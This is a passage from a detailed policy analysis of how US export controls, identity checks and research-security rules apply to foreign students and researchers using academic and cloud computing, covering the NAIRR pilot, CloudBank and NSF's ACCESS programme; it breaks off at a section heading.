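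For a typical academic project, take a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Suppose that a research group trains a model on it for a full year at 40% utilisation:

8 chips × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 10<sup>23</sup> operations

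The threshold for general-purpose models in the 2023 executive order was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a thousand times as many. At the same utilisation, the group would need about 8,000 H100s to reach it in a year, or more than 32,000 to reach it in 90 days. A chemistry student of any nationality with access to one server would fall far short of it.

The margin is smaller for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The same order set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for these models, as part of a separate reporting duty for developers. One server could reach that threshold in about a year. A scale exemption based only on the general threshold would therefore exempt work that the government had singled out as sensitive.

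A threshold should apply to each training run rather than to a whole account. If a thousand research groups each ran such a server under one university contract, the account would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year without anyone having trained a large model. Someone could try to avoid a per-run threshold by splitting a run across several accounts. Splitting is technically awkward because large training runs need fast connections between chips, but it is a reason to keep at least basic information on account holders, since a provider that knew nothing about its customers would find it harder to spot.

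A more serious objection is that much misuse needs little computing. A rented server can send phishing emails, control hacked machines or store stolen files without training anything. Running or adapting an existing AI model also takes far less computing than training a large one from scratch. These uses are close to the original concern of the 2021 order, and the 2024 proposal accordingly requires customer identification for accounts of any size, including free trials. The small scale of academic computing is therefore a good reason to exempt academic users from training reports, but not from customer identification, which is meant to help investigators trace attacks.

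To trace a user, the provider needs a reliable way to link an account to a person, which doesn't require inspecting every student's passport. A well-run enterprise account already provides that link, but a personal account may not.

If small scale justifies an exemption, the exemption should cover every customer operating at that scale, not only universities. A two-person start-up with an eight-chip server poses the same risk of training a frontier model as a university with the same server, so it should be exempt too. A university project with 8,000 chips should not be exempt, however open its research. Treating a student differently from a start-up founder with the same server needs another justification, and the best one is that the university has already checked the student's identity. That supports delegated verification, provided that the university can show what it checked.

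## Foreign students and visiting scholars under US export and research security rules

The 2024 cloud proposal would treat a foreign student living in Illinois as a US person, but the export control rules already in force, BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), treat her as a foreign person wherever she lives. Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The EAR can therefore treat a conversation with a Chinese student in an Illinois laboratory as an export to China.

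### Deemed exports and fundamental research

A deemed export happens when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a student born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the design files for an advanced chip. Handing over the files is a release, and so is letting someone inspect equipment in a way that reveals what the files contain, though standing beside a server rack normally doesn't reveal this.

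The deemed export rule covers source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A university can therefore let a Chinese student run a controlled simulation program on the campus cluster, but may need a licence before showing her the source code. If she takes a copy of the compiled program to Beijing on a laptop, she makes an ordinary export.

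Most academic work escapes these limits through the fundamental research exclusion. The EAR do not apply to technology or software that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics if three conditions hold:

- researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and share them broadly
- the researchers intend to publish these results
- they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons

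A company that sponsors the work may still read a draft to check that it does not reveal the company's secrets or spoil a patent application, but this does not extend to a right to veto publication.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. A chemistry student can explain her new simulation method to anyone. But if a chip maker lends her laboratory confidential design documents to help it tune its software, those documents remain controlled even though the laboratory will publish its results. The exclusion also doesn't cover hardware, so a university can't justify shipping an H100 to a partner in China by saying that the project is open.

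A university has to know the recipient's citizenship and residence status to determine whether a release of controlled technology needs a licence. The admissions office has this information for foreign students, but the supervisor who keeps the design documents may not. A computing centre that releases no controlled technology doesn't need it for deemed export purposes.

### Using a chip without receiving it

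A student who runs a job on a remote H100 sends in a program and data and gets back results. The chip stays in its rack, and she learns nothing about how to make one. On this reasoning, BIS concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly concluded that a foreigner abroad could use software hosted on a US server without an export taking place, as long as she could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

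Giving someone remote access to a cluster does not count as exporting it, so companies could rent computing hardware remotely instead of importing it, as Egan and Heim described in 2023. The rule was mostly a convenience for universities, since it lets a Chinese doctoral student home for the winter break log in to her university's cluster from Shanghai. The university could still make an export if she downloads controlled files that fall outside the fundamental research exclusion.

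BIS has since narrowed its position in steps. In May 2025 it warned that Americans might need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction, including by renting out computing. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licences for certain chip exports to China added the condition that the buyer use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely. A university in Beijing that bought chips under such a licence would therefore have to vet its remote users, while one in Illinois that bought the same chips would not.

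### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), a House bill, would bring remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators David McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, lead a companion bill.

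The bill is not law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists it as still before the Senate Banking Committee, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) is among those who want to block rented access to restricted chips. It argued for this in June, five months before the Commerce Department acted on part of the problem.

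The bill's definition of remote access could affect foreign students in the United States. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes it as access "by a foreign person through a network connection" from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The quoted wording does not require the user to be abroad. It could cover a Chinese student who connects from her dormitory to a cluster across campus, because she is a foreign person under export law and is in a different location from the chips.

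The bill would cover access only if the Secretary of Commerce determined that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie infers that the bill might not affect some cloud services. A determination limited to large training runs would affect almost no students, but one covering any use of an advanced chip by certain nationals would make access depend on citizenship.

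### The November 2026 rule

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain foreign entities. These are entities headquartered, or with an ultimate parent company headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran but not Turkey. The licence requirement applies to the movement of the chips, so it does not depend on whether remote access is itself an export.

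BIS will review licence applications case by case. The requirement also applies to a data centre that starts serving such customers after its chips arrive. A centre that was already serving them when the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Ranking systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

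989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

About 750 H100s, or 95 of the eight-chip servers in the earlier example, would therefore reach the TPP threshold. Nvidia's later B200 chips each have more than twice the TPP of an H100, so about 330 of them would be enough. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, a tenth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order.

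TPP measures capacity, so running the same chips for fewer hours doesn't bring a data centre below the limit. Spreading them over several sites may not either. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators to consider keeping the computing they supply to customers from D:5 countries separate from the rest, which suggests that such customers may count together. If they do, ten Chinese universities with 80 H100s each at one site in Malaysia would exceed the threshold, although none of them would come close alone.

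#### Whether a university is a company

BIS's summary of the rule refers to "companies", but its explanation of the licence requirement refers to "an entity" with headquarters in the countries concerned. Law firms have followed both wordings, with Morrison Foerster describing the customers as companies and Wiley Rein describing them as entities.

The broader reading is more likely to be right, because a university is an entity in the ordinary sense of the word and the Entity List already includes Chinese universities. BIS also calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing limits on chip shipments, which it says apply to entities with headquarters in those countries. Until BIS clarifies the point, a data centre abroad that sells computing to a Chinese university would be wise to count it towards the threshold. Universities can ask BIS for clarification during the comment period,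 which runs until January 19, 2027.

On either reading, the test applies to the organisation that receives the computing. A Chinese citizen enrolled at the National University of Singapore belongs to a Singaporean institution, so her citizenship alone does not make her computing jobs meet the test. A joint-venture campus in China is harder to classify. Duke Kunshan University has an American parent university and a Chinese one, but its own headquarters are in China, which is probably enough to meet the test.

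#### Whether data centres in the United States are covered

The phrase "wherever located" in BIS's explanation of the rule almost certainly does not include a university machine room in Illinois, because the licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The EAR defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a single foreign country. A US university that buys chips from a US dealer and installs them in the US does none of these things. BIS's summary also refers to "overseas data centers", and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing evasion through data centres in "third countries".

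The rule therefore does not change a Chinese student's access to a US campus cluster, a US commercial cloud or a national machine. It also keeps the older BIS position for a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the old exception for remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

Universities outside the US face more requirements. One that runs a large cluster would need to know how much of its capacity serves partners from D:5 countries. BIS also requires data centres to investigate whether people in those countries own or control their customers. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. A Brazilian university that wants its own cluster may therefore have to wait for a licence even if it has no Chinese partners.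 A US university's branch campus in Singapore might qualify for the exception for organisations headquartered in the US, though BIS again describes these as "companies".

Under the licence requirement, a data centre has to establish who its institutional customer is, where that customer is headquartered and who controls it. The requirement does not call for passport checks on individual students. As with the 2024 proposal, a data centre could do all this without knowing who logs in.

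### Four people and four tests

These rules rely on different facts about a person. The deemed export rule depends mainly on citizenship and residence status, the 2024 cloud proposal gives great weight to location, the Entity List names organisations, and the November rule depends on where an organisation is headquartered. The table applies a simplified version of each test to someone who wants time on a US university's machine, so it shows how the tests differ rather than what current law requires. The listed university is Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the Entity List.

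| User | Nationality: citizen of a D:5 country? | Location: logging in from a D:5 country? | Employer: works for a listed institution? | Headquarters: computing for an entity based in a D:5 country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student on a US campus | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same student, logging in from China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Italian visiting scholar in the US, on leave from Beihang | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the work is for Beihang |
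| US professor in the US with a second post at Beihang | No | No | Yes, if second posts count | Yes, if the work is for Beihang |

A nationality test restricts the student, who has no link to Beihang, and admits the two people who do. Most visiting scholars from Beihang are presumably Chinese citizens, so the test would stop many of the people who concern the government. But it would also stop every other Chinese student, and it would miss the professor. As a US citizen, she can receive controlled technology in the United States without a deemed export, but if she takes it to Beihang, she makes an actual export to a listed institution.

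The result of the location test changes when the student flies to China. This makes some sense for files, because the Chinese authorities could access data on a laptop in Shanghai. It makes less sense for computing power, because the student runs the same chemistry jobs for the same supervisor before and after her flight.

Nationality is the easiest fact to establish. The university has it on file for every foreign student, but an outside computing centre does not receive it at login and has to ask for it.

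**Location** is the only one of the four facts that the provider can observe itself, through the user's internet address. The address is weak evidence because many universities ask travelling students to connect through a virtual private network (VPN). If a student in Shanghai connects through a university VPN in Illinois, the provider sees an Illinois address. The university's VPN logs may show the connection from Shanghai, but the provider has no routine access to them.

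Employment records are scattered. The department that invited the Italian scholar probably has his CV, and his visa application lists his employer, but the computing centre sees neither. The university's research office keeps the disclosures that senior researchers make when they apply for federal grants, and the professor's second post should appear there. Doctoral students added to a project usually make no such disclosure. Software that searches for only one version of an employer's name will also miss records that use another. Beihang, for example, is also known as the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

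An institution's headquarters are easy to look up, but it is harder to establish whom an individual's work is for. The Italian scholar may be running jobs for his American host, for Beihang, or for a paper that will carry both names. Only he and the principal investigator are likely to know, and they may disagree in good faith.

Better identity proofing would help with the first of these tests and very little with the others.

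### Funding conditions on collaboration

Export controls do not by themselves stop a US professor from writing an open paper with a colleague at Beihang. The Entity List restricts items that are subject to the EAR, and the results of fundamental research are not. Research funders can set stricter conditions on their funding, as NSF did in 2026 when it prohibited collaborations with listed entities.

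Such a prohibition applies to the partner institution, so it resembles the employer test more than the nationality test. Its effect on computing depends on what counts as a collaboration. Joint authorship is an obvious case, and adding a Beihang employee to a compute allocation is nearly as clear, since the allocation exists to support a shared project. It is harder to say whether the Italian scholar collaborates on behalf of Beihang while he is on leave, or whether the professor's second post makes all her American work a collaboration with her other employer.

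The Entity List concerns exports, while the Defense Department keeps separate lists of Chinese military companies and of foreign institutions with problematic research ties. An institution can be on one list but not the others, so a university that screens only against the Entity List could clear a partner that the Defense Department has listed. A partner may also be added to a list during a project.

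The Pentagon also acted through institutions in 2026, when it issued an order to 30 universities. Addressing universities is practical because they hold employment and disclosure records that computing centres lack. But this approach leaves gaps, because a user at one of the 30 may share an allocation with colleagues at universities that received no order.

### Nationality or affiliation

A listed institution can work through a subsidiary, a new laboratory or a partner that no agency has yet named, and the government has to discover each one. This is a good reason for country-wide limits such as the November rule, which covers every customer with headquarters in a D:5 country. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, took the broad view in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the most advanced US chips are "simply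 not for sale to our foremost enemy".

Supporters of limits on individuals add that even a well-meaning student may pose a risk. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, so officials could put pressure on her or her family after she has passed every check. A rule covering everyone from a country is also easy to apply, because a clerk can read a passport in a minute, whereas investigating someone's employers, funders and past projects may take weeks.

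The argument about companies doesn't carry over well to students. A company can rent thousands of chips and hide its owners behind a subsidiary, whereas a doctoral student usually works on a project her supervisor chose, with an approved amount of computing. BIS does not require a licence for an overseas data centre that supplies a Chinese company with 700 H100s. If the concern is the training of advanced AI models, it would be odd to treat a Chinese student's use of eight as a greater danger.

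Small amounts of computing can matter for other reasons. Someone could use a modest cluster to simulate a missile component, and could also learn valuable methods from the research group. This risk depends on the project and on who will receive the results. A tie to a military university is much better evidence of it than nationality. An affiliation test would also cover an American professor with such a tie, whom a nationality test would miss.

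In a hypothetical programme with 1,000 Chinese users, five secretly work for listed institutions. A ban on all Chinese users would remove those five along with 995 others. An affiliation check might find three of the five and wrongly stop ten other users. Which is better depends mainly on how much damage the two missed users could do. If each has a few servers for open chemistry research, losing 995 researchers is a very large sacrifice to stop them. If each could use thousands of chips, the ban looks more reasonable, but so does a limit on how much computing any new user can have, regardless of nationality.

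Critics also object that country-wide limits are discriminatory. The limits burden people because of a citizenship that most acquired at birth, and suspicion tends to spread to Americans of Chinese descent. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a prosecution programme whose defendants included many academics, after concluding that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

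Defenders reply that citizenship is not race, since a limit on Chinese citizens does not apply to Chinese Americans, and that export law has distinguished between nationalities for decades. They can also point out that a fixed rule gives officials less room for prejudice than individual risk reviews do, because a reviewer who distrusts Chinese names can find something suspicious in any CV.

This reply is a good argument against vague risk reviews, but an affiliation rule can be just as mechanical as a nationality rule if it applies the same published lists and questions to every user. The reply also relies on institutions applying a citizenship rule accurately. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over its hiring checks. The company had combined its export control and work authorization checks, and had asked permanent residents for foreign passports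 that the law did not require. A university that extended citizenship checks from the few projects with controlled technology to everyone with a login could easily make similar mistakes.

Nationality limits may also jeopardize a project's eligibility for the exclusion that keeps most academic research outside the EAR. Until 2016, the regulations listed restrictions on non-citizens' participation among the national security controls that could narrow the exclusion. The current wording is more general, but the exclusion still applies only if researchers have accepted no restrictions for national security reasons. A university that agreed to exclude Chinese students from an open project might therefore make the results harder to share with all other foreign students.

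Affiliation tests often rely on what people disclose, which is a serious weakness because a dishonest scholar can leave Beihang off his CV. Checking publications, where authors normally state their employer, would catch some omissions with little effort. Individual reviews, which the Energy Department runs for foreign nationals at its laboratories, can go deeper, but they are too slow for every student who needs a few hours on a cluster.

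For ordinary academic computing, it is better to ask every user, American or foreign, about current employers and second posts, and to check citizenship only for projects that release controlled technology. The university should ask these questions because it can compare the answers with its personnel and grant records. It would then have to tell the computing centre that it had done so, but the federations' login statement has no standard field for that.

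## Research credits and the NAIRR pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives US researchers and teachers free access to public supercomputers and commercial AI services. It uses a form to collect information that the login statement leaves out. People who join a project attest that they work through an institution in the United States, and most of the machines and services don't require a passport check.

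### Origin and size

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created a task force to study a national AI resource, and NSF opened a two-year pilot in January 2024, according to UIDP, a network of universities and companies. The October 2023 executive order on AI had given NSF 90 days to start the pilot (NSF, 2025). The pilot continued after the order was revoked.

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reports that after 18 months the pilot involved 14 federal agencies besides NSF, 28 private partners and over 400 research teams and educators. A year later, NSF counted more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, gives a figure of about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, which probably differs from NSF's because it includes teaching. There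 seems to be no exact count of individual users, whom NSF describes only as "thousands".

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park as cloud providers, and OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that offer AI models. As of January 2026, contributions from AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service were paused. Microsoft has offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud.

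The public machines on the same list have about 1,360 H100-class chips in total. If they all ran for a year at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, they would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a sixth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 order. Adding the older chips on the list would not raise the total to the threshold, so fear of secret frontier training is a weak reason for identity checks here too.

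### From application to login

Applicants may come from universities, non-profits, government agencies, or start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from a government computing centre in Illinois. A standard research request goes through five steps:

1. The PI submits a proposal of up to three pages, a CV and a list of all team members, including students.
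2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal.
3. A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches successful projects to machines or services.
4. The resource provider sets up the project, which takes one to three weeks.
5. The PI adds any further users through the NAIRR portal, and each of them completes an attestation form.

| Step | Identity | Institution | Nationality |
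|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The PI supplies names and a CV | The pilot rejects personal email addresses such as Gmail | The PI states the team's citizenship for a few restricted federal machines |
| Review | Reviewers read the CV, but verifying it is not among their criteria | Reviewers see the stated affiliation | Not among the criteria |
| Matching | No check | Each provider may have its own eligibility rules | A few providers require US citizenship |
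| Project set-up | The provider receives names and email addresses | The provider relies on the earlier steps | Restricted facilities make their own checks |
| Adding users | The PI names each user | The PI and the user both attest to it | No general requirement |

The last two steps vary by machine. To add a user to Neocortex, an AI system at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), the PI signs in to the NAIRR portal with ORCID, according to PSC's *Accounts*. Because an ORCID sign-in carries no assurance level, the PI who vouches for the team may have a less trustworthy login than the students on it. PSC also tells PIs that new users need an ACCESS ID, so the Turkish doctoral student would go through the same unverified ACCESS registration as before.

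Under the forged-passport test, NAIRR users are exempt from identity proofing. A university that carelessly enrolled a forger would not break the pilot's rules if the forger really belonged to the university. The pilot checks affiliation, but on modest evidence. Graduates sometimes keep their university email addresses, and the two people who sign the attestations both want the new user to have access. Removing a user also depends on the PI, whom PSC asks to file a support ticket when a team member leaves. If the PI forgets, a student who has left may keep her account until the project ends, though most projects last no more than a year.

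Researchers must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, while students on a NAIRR-supported course must be in the country themselves. If the Turkish student spent the summer in Ankara, she could probably keep running research jobs for her supervisor but could not take part in a NAIRR-supported course. The Italian scholar on leave from Beihang could qualify through his American host, because the pilot's general requirements do not mention other employers, but his ACCESS account may still subject him to that programme's restrictions.

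The pilot handles export controls through the proposal. Applicants must disclose whether a project involves export-controlled code, and they state their citizenship only where a particular machine requires it. This is close to the selective approach that suits ordinary academic computing, but it works only if the PI recognises controlled code and reports it.

Some end users never appear on any form. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives as a model a request for $16,000 of OpenAI credits to run a public data portal with about a million visitors a month. The rule that all users must work through a US organisation can only refer to the portal's staff, since nobody could collect attestations from a million visitors.

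### What the company giving the credits learns

Company representatives sit on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the pilot to hide their requests from private partners, which implies that the partners can normally see who is applying. A company may therefore know the PI's name, institution and research plan before it contributes any resources, whereas ordinary cloud customers rarely have to explain what they want to compute.

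In the pilot's Deep Partnerships, companies work closely with selected research teams. In 2025, Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on drugs, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships*. UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* says recipients had to be ready for follow-up interviews. Microsoft would get to know the project leaders well, but it could easily never meet a student who joined halfway through. This gap matters for a chip-design project because some chip technology is subject to deemed export rules.

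Once the work starts, what the company learns depends, as with other research credits, on whose account receives them.

### CloudBank

CloudBank is an NSF-funded service, run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), that manages commercial cloud accounts for researchers. ACCESS's *CloudBank Research* describes awards in dollars, available through ACCESS or NAIRR, that researchers can spend with AWS, Google, IBM or Microsoft. CloudBank's portal creates the cloud accounts. The researcher decides which authorised users may sign in to them, and those users do so with their ACCESS credentials. CloudBank monitors their spending.

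Clemson University's *CloudBank* lists the requirements for requesting an award, none of which is an identity document: an ACCESS account with an institutional email address, a cost estimate, a CV and details of any supporting grant.

Several organizations can stand between the cloud company and the student. When CloudBank launched, it used Strategic Blue to handle contracts and billing so that it didn't have to deal with each cloud provider separately, according to UC San Diego's *National Science Foundation-funded CloudBank Now Operational*. If that arrangement still holds, Amazon would have to trace a suspicious job through Strategic Blue, CloudBank and the PI's project to reach the student, and each step could cause a delay. But CloudBank can link an account to a project and an ACCESS user, which Amazon could not do for a student who had typed in her own details.

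CloudBank supplies commercial cloud services to other people's projects, so it might have counted as a reseller under the 2024 cloud proposal. It would then have had to establish which of its customers were US persons.

CloudBank entered production as an ACCESS resource in December 2025. The risk from any one account is probably small, because ACCESS directs large computing jobs and heavy GPU work to its other machines.

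### The companies' own credit schemes

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also give credits directly to academics. Their terms change often, and these date from about 2025. Amazon accepted research proposals from faculty, research staff and graduate students, with a limit of $5,000 for students. Google offered research credits to faculty, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students in eligible countries, with a limit of $1,000 for doctoral students. Microsoft made its larger awards mainly through calls for proposals, but its Azure for Students offer gave individual students $100.

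| Scheme | Can a student apply alone? | Evidence of affiliation | Payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research request | Unclear; the rules refer to "researchers and educators" | Institutional email address and CV | None |
| CloudBank through ACCESS | Graduate students, under the general ACCESS rules | Institutional email address and CV | None |
| Amazon research credits | Graduate students | Stated affiliation and a research proposal | Usually a card, to open the account |
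| Google research credits | Doctoral students | Institutional email address and a research proposal | Usually a card or bank account |
| Azure for Students | Yes | University email address | None |

The scheme that gives the fewest credits is the easiest one for an undergraduate to use on her own. This is sensible, since $100 pays for perhaps a day or two on a single advanced chip. But the company schemes place credits in an account that the student may have opened herself, outside her university's contract. CloudBank would give her the same Amazon services through an account that other people can already link to her.

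### Whether proposal review can replace an identity check

An invented professor would have trouble getting through the NAIRR pilot's application process. Reviewers judge whether the method is feasible and whether the team has the experience to carry it out. Reading a scientist's proposal, CV and publications may seem to tell a reviewer more about her than a clerk learns from a quick look at her passport. The pilot also expects applicants to have research funding already, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a funder has often examined the same person. The pilot then publishes each PI's name, affiliation and project.

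Impersonating a real professor would be much easier. Her CV and publications are public, and a language model can turn them into a competent three-page proposal. The impostor would mainly need access to her institutional email, so protection against impersonation comes from the security of her university account, and review adds little.

Reviewers also don't see the names of many people who use the computing. Suppose a professor names two students in her proposal and adds six more people during the year. The reviewers would have seen three of the nine names and perhaps one CV. Requests for start-up projects, which last up to three months, get an even lighter review. According to Michael and Middelkoop, applicants submit an online form with an optional one-page document, and the pilot reviews the request within two weeks.

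Proposal review is much better at testing purpose and scale. Michael and Middelkoop criticise a sample request for 18,000 node-hours, or 72,000 chip-hours at four chips per node. The applicants mentioned experiments of roughly 500 to 2,000 chip-hours each, but didn't show how these added up to the total. When reviewers insist on seeing that arithmetic, it is harder for applicants to obtain a large surplus and divert it to something else. A passport check would not prevent diversion, so a programme that needs to guard against both impersonation and diversion needs review as well as some evidence of identity.

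### Whether free credits need stricter checks

Some people argue that providers should check recipients of free credits more strictly than paying customers. A payment card gives the provider a name and a billing address, and a bank has usually identified the cardholder. Free credits come without that record and may attract people who would never pay for the computing, such as cryptocurrency miners.

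Payment records are less useful for identifying users than this argument implies. If a card is stolen, its records lead investigators to the person it was stolen from. A university's invoice identifies the university, so a cloud company learns no more about the students on a paid enterprise account than it would if the credits were free.

Awards also create records, and an investigator would learn more from them than from a prepaid card. A NAIRR project leaves a proposal, an institutional email address, attestation forms and a public entry with the PI's name. According to UCF's *NSF CloudBank*, researchers receive no invoices for services they use through CloudBank. CloudBank still charges their use to a particular project.

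The argument is stronger for credits that someone can claim in minutes and spend on a self-opened account, where the company may have only what the user typed. Asking for a card would help somewhat, but it would exclude students who don't have one, including many who have just arrived from abroad. A federated university login would be a better requirement because it costs the student nothing and the company would know which university to contact if something went wrong.

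### The operations centre and the regional hubs

In September 2026 NSF awarded SDSC, part of UC San Diego, $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. The centre will coordinate the resource providers, build a single national portal, support users and take over functions from the pilot. Neither NSF's announcement nor Bruch's article mentions how the centre will vet users.

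NSF's 2025 call for proposals was slightly more specific. It made the centre responsible for setting "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" and required user access controls on the portal "as appropriate". It also asked for leaders with experience in research security. But it set no assurance level and did not mention identity proofing, so the centre has wide discretion.

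The centre has 12 months to replace the pilot's website and submit a plan for handling allocations and user support, and 24 months to complete the transition. The pilot has so far left privacy and security to each resource provider. A common portal would make it easier to ask for a university login with a REFEDS assurance level instead of an ORCID sign-in. The centre would need another route for start-ups and for colleges whose logins don't include an assurance level. SDSC already runs CloudBank, so it could use the same checks for CloudBank and the portal.

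A $100 million NSF programme of state and regional hubs, announced in August 2026, could make user vetting less uniform. Each hub will be a consortium of universities and colleges, ideally with companies, charities and state governments. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and training, but each hub must find its own money for computing. NSF expects to make about ten awards per cycle, and the first proposals were due on November 4, 2026.

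NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) requires applicants to describe how members will request and receive computing. It includes no specific rule on identity checks, nationality or restricted-party lists for users, so hubs could adopt different policies.

The hubs may also have more varied users than NAIRR. NSF suggests that they form research partnerships with regional companies and offer programmes for high-school students who take college courses. A company engineer has no university to confirm her identity, and a small college may never have sent an assurance level to anyone.

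*NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NSF encourages hubs to connect with national resources so that they can share spare capacity. This sharing makes differences between hubs' policies matter more, because a user whom one hub admitted based only on an email address might then run jobs on a machine whose owner expected stricter checks. NSF could reduce this risk by requiring hubs that share capacity to state which checks each user has passed. The REFEDS levels already provide a vocabulary for this.

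## The 2026 dispute over foreign users of NSF's ACCESS supercomputing programme

In January 2026 a congressional committee warned that Chinese military universities could get into US supercomputers through ACCESS, the national programme whose accounts many NAIRR users also need. The committee's main evidence was a login menu, which can't show that anyone from those universities used a machine. But ACCESS's minutes suggest that the programme knew too little about its users to rule this out. In response to the warning, NSF told ACCESS to check international users before approving their projects, though neither NSF nor the committee asked for passport checks.

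### Who approves, who vets and who opens the account

NSF funds ACCESS through five awards, which cover allocations, user support, operations, usage statistics and a coordination office. It also funds many of the machines on which ACCESS allocates time, through separate awards to the universities that run them. The leaders of the five awards meet as an Executive Council, with representatives of the resource providers and NSF staff. The council's published minutes are the best public source on the dispute, but they are terse, and it is sometimes unclear whether anyone agreed with a remark.

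Three parties have to act before a new user can run a job:

1. ACCESS approves a project led by a PI and awards it credits. The smallest projects need only an abstract.
2. The PI asks to exchange the credits for time on a particular machine and adds users to the project. ACCESS also lets a co-PI or an "allocation manager" add them.
3. The resource provider approves the exchange and opens accounts on its machine.

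PIs have the heaviest vetting duties. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), they must vet everyone they add, remove people who are no longer authorised, and make sure no user falls under a federal research security prohibition. By adding someone, a PI also attests that the ACCESS ID belongs to the intended person.

That attestation mainly guards against adding the wrong person when several share a name. It is not identity proofing, because a PI could honestly make it for a colleague who has always used a false name. ACCESS users therefore remain exempt from identity proofing.

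PIs are good judges of whether a collaborator contributes to the research, and ACCESS relies on this when it forbids a PI to act merely as a proxy for a foreign researcher. PIs are worse at screening, since a chemistry professor has no particular skill in searching restricted-party lists and usually wants the new user to get access quickly.

### The rules of autumn 2025

ACCESS had begun to tighten its rules before the committee wrote to NSF. ACCESS's minutes of September 2, 2025 describe software changes that would stop people without an institution from applying for an allocation or joining a project. Anyone with a personal email address would have to update their profile first. ACCESS announced the email rule on September 24 in its *Important update* (2025).

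The rule applied to new requests and did not cancel existing allocations. One user whose email address didn't match their institution would block all of a project's new requests, including requests for more time. This gave PIs a reason to correct their user lists, but a user with a Gmail address could keep running jobs until the project needed to make a new request.

On September 30 NSF ordered resource providers to keep anyone associated with four restricted-party lists off equipment bought with its awards. ACCESS (2025) announced the same restriction for its users the next day, alongside the existing one on state sponsors of terrorism. Because NSF's order applied to equipment, it also covered people who use a machine without going through ACCESS.

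Neither announcement defined "associated with". An employee of a listed university is clearly associated with it, but a former student or a scholar with an unpaid title may not be.

ACCESS had already removed eight users because of their affiliations with institutions on the Entity List, according to its minutes of September 30, 2025. By October 7, according to that day's minutes, the allocations team had a software interface for searching the lists automatically.

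### The committee's letter

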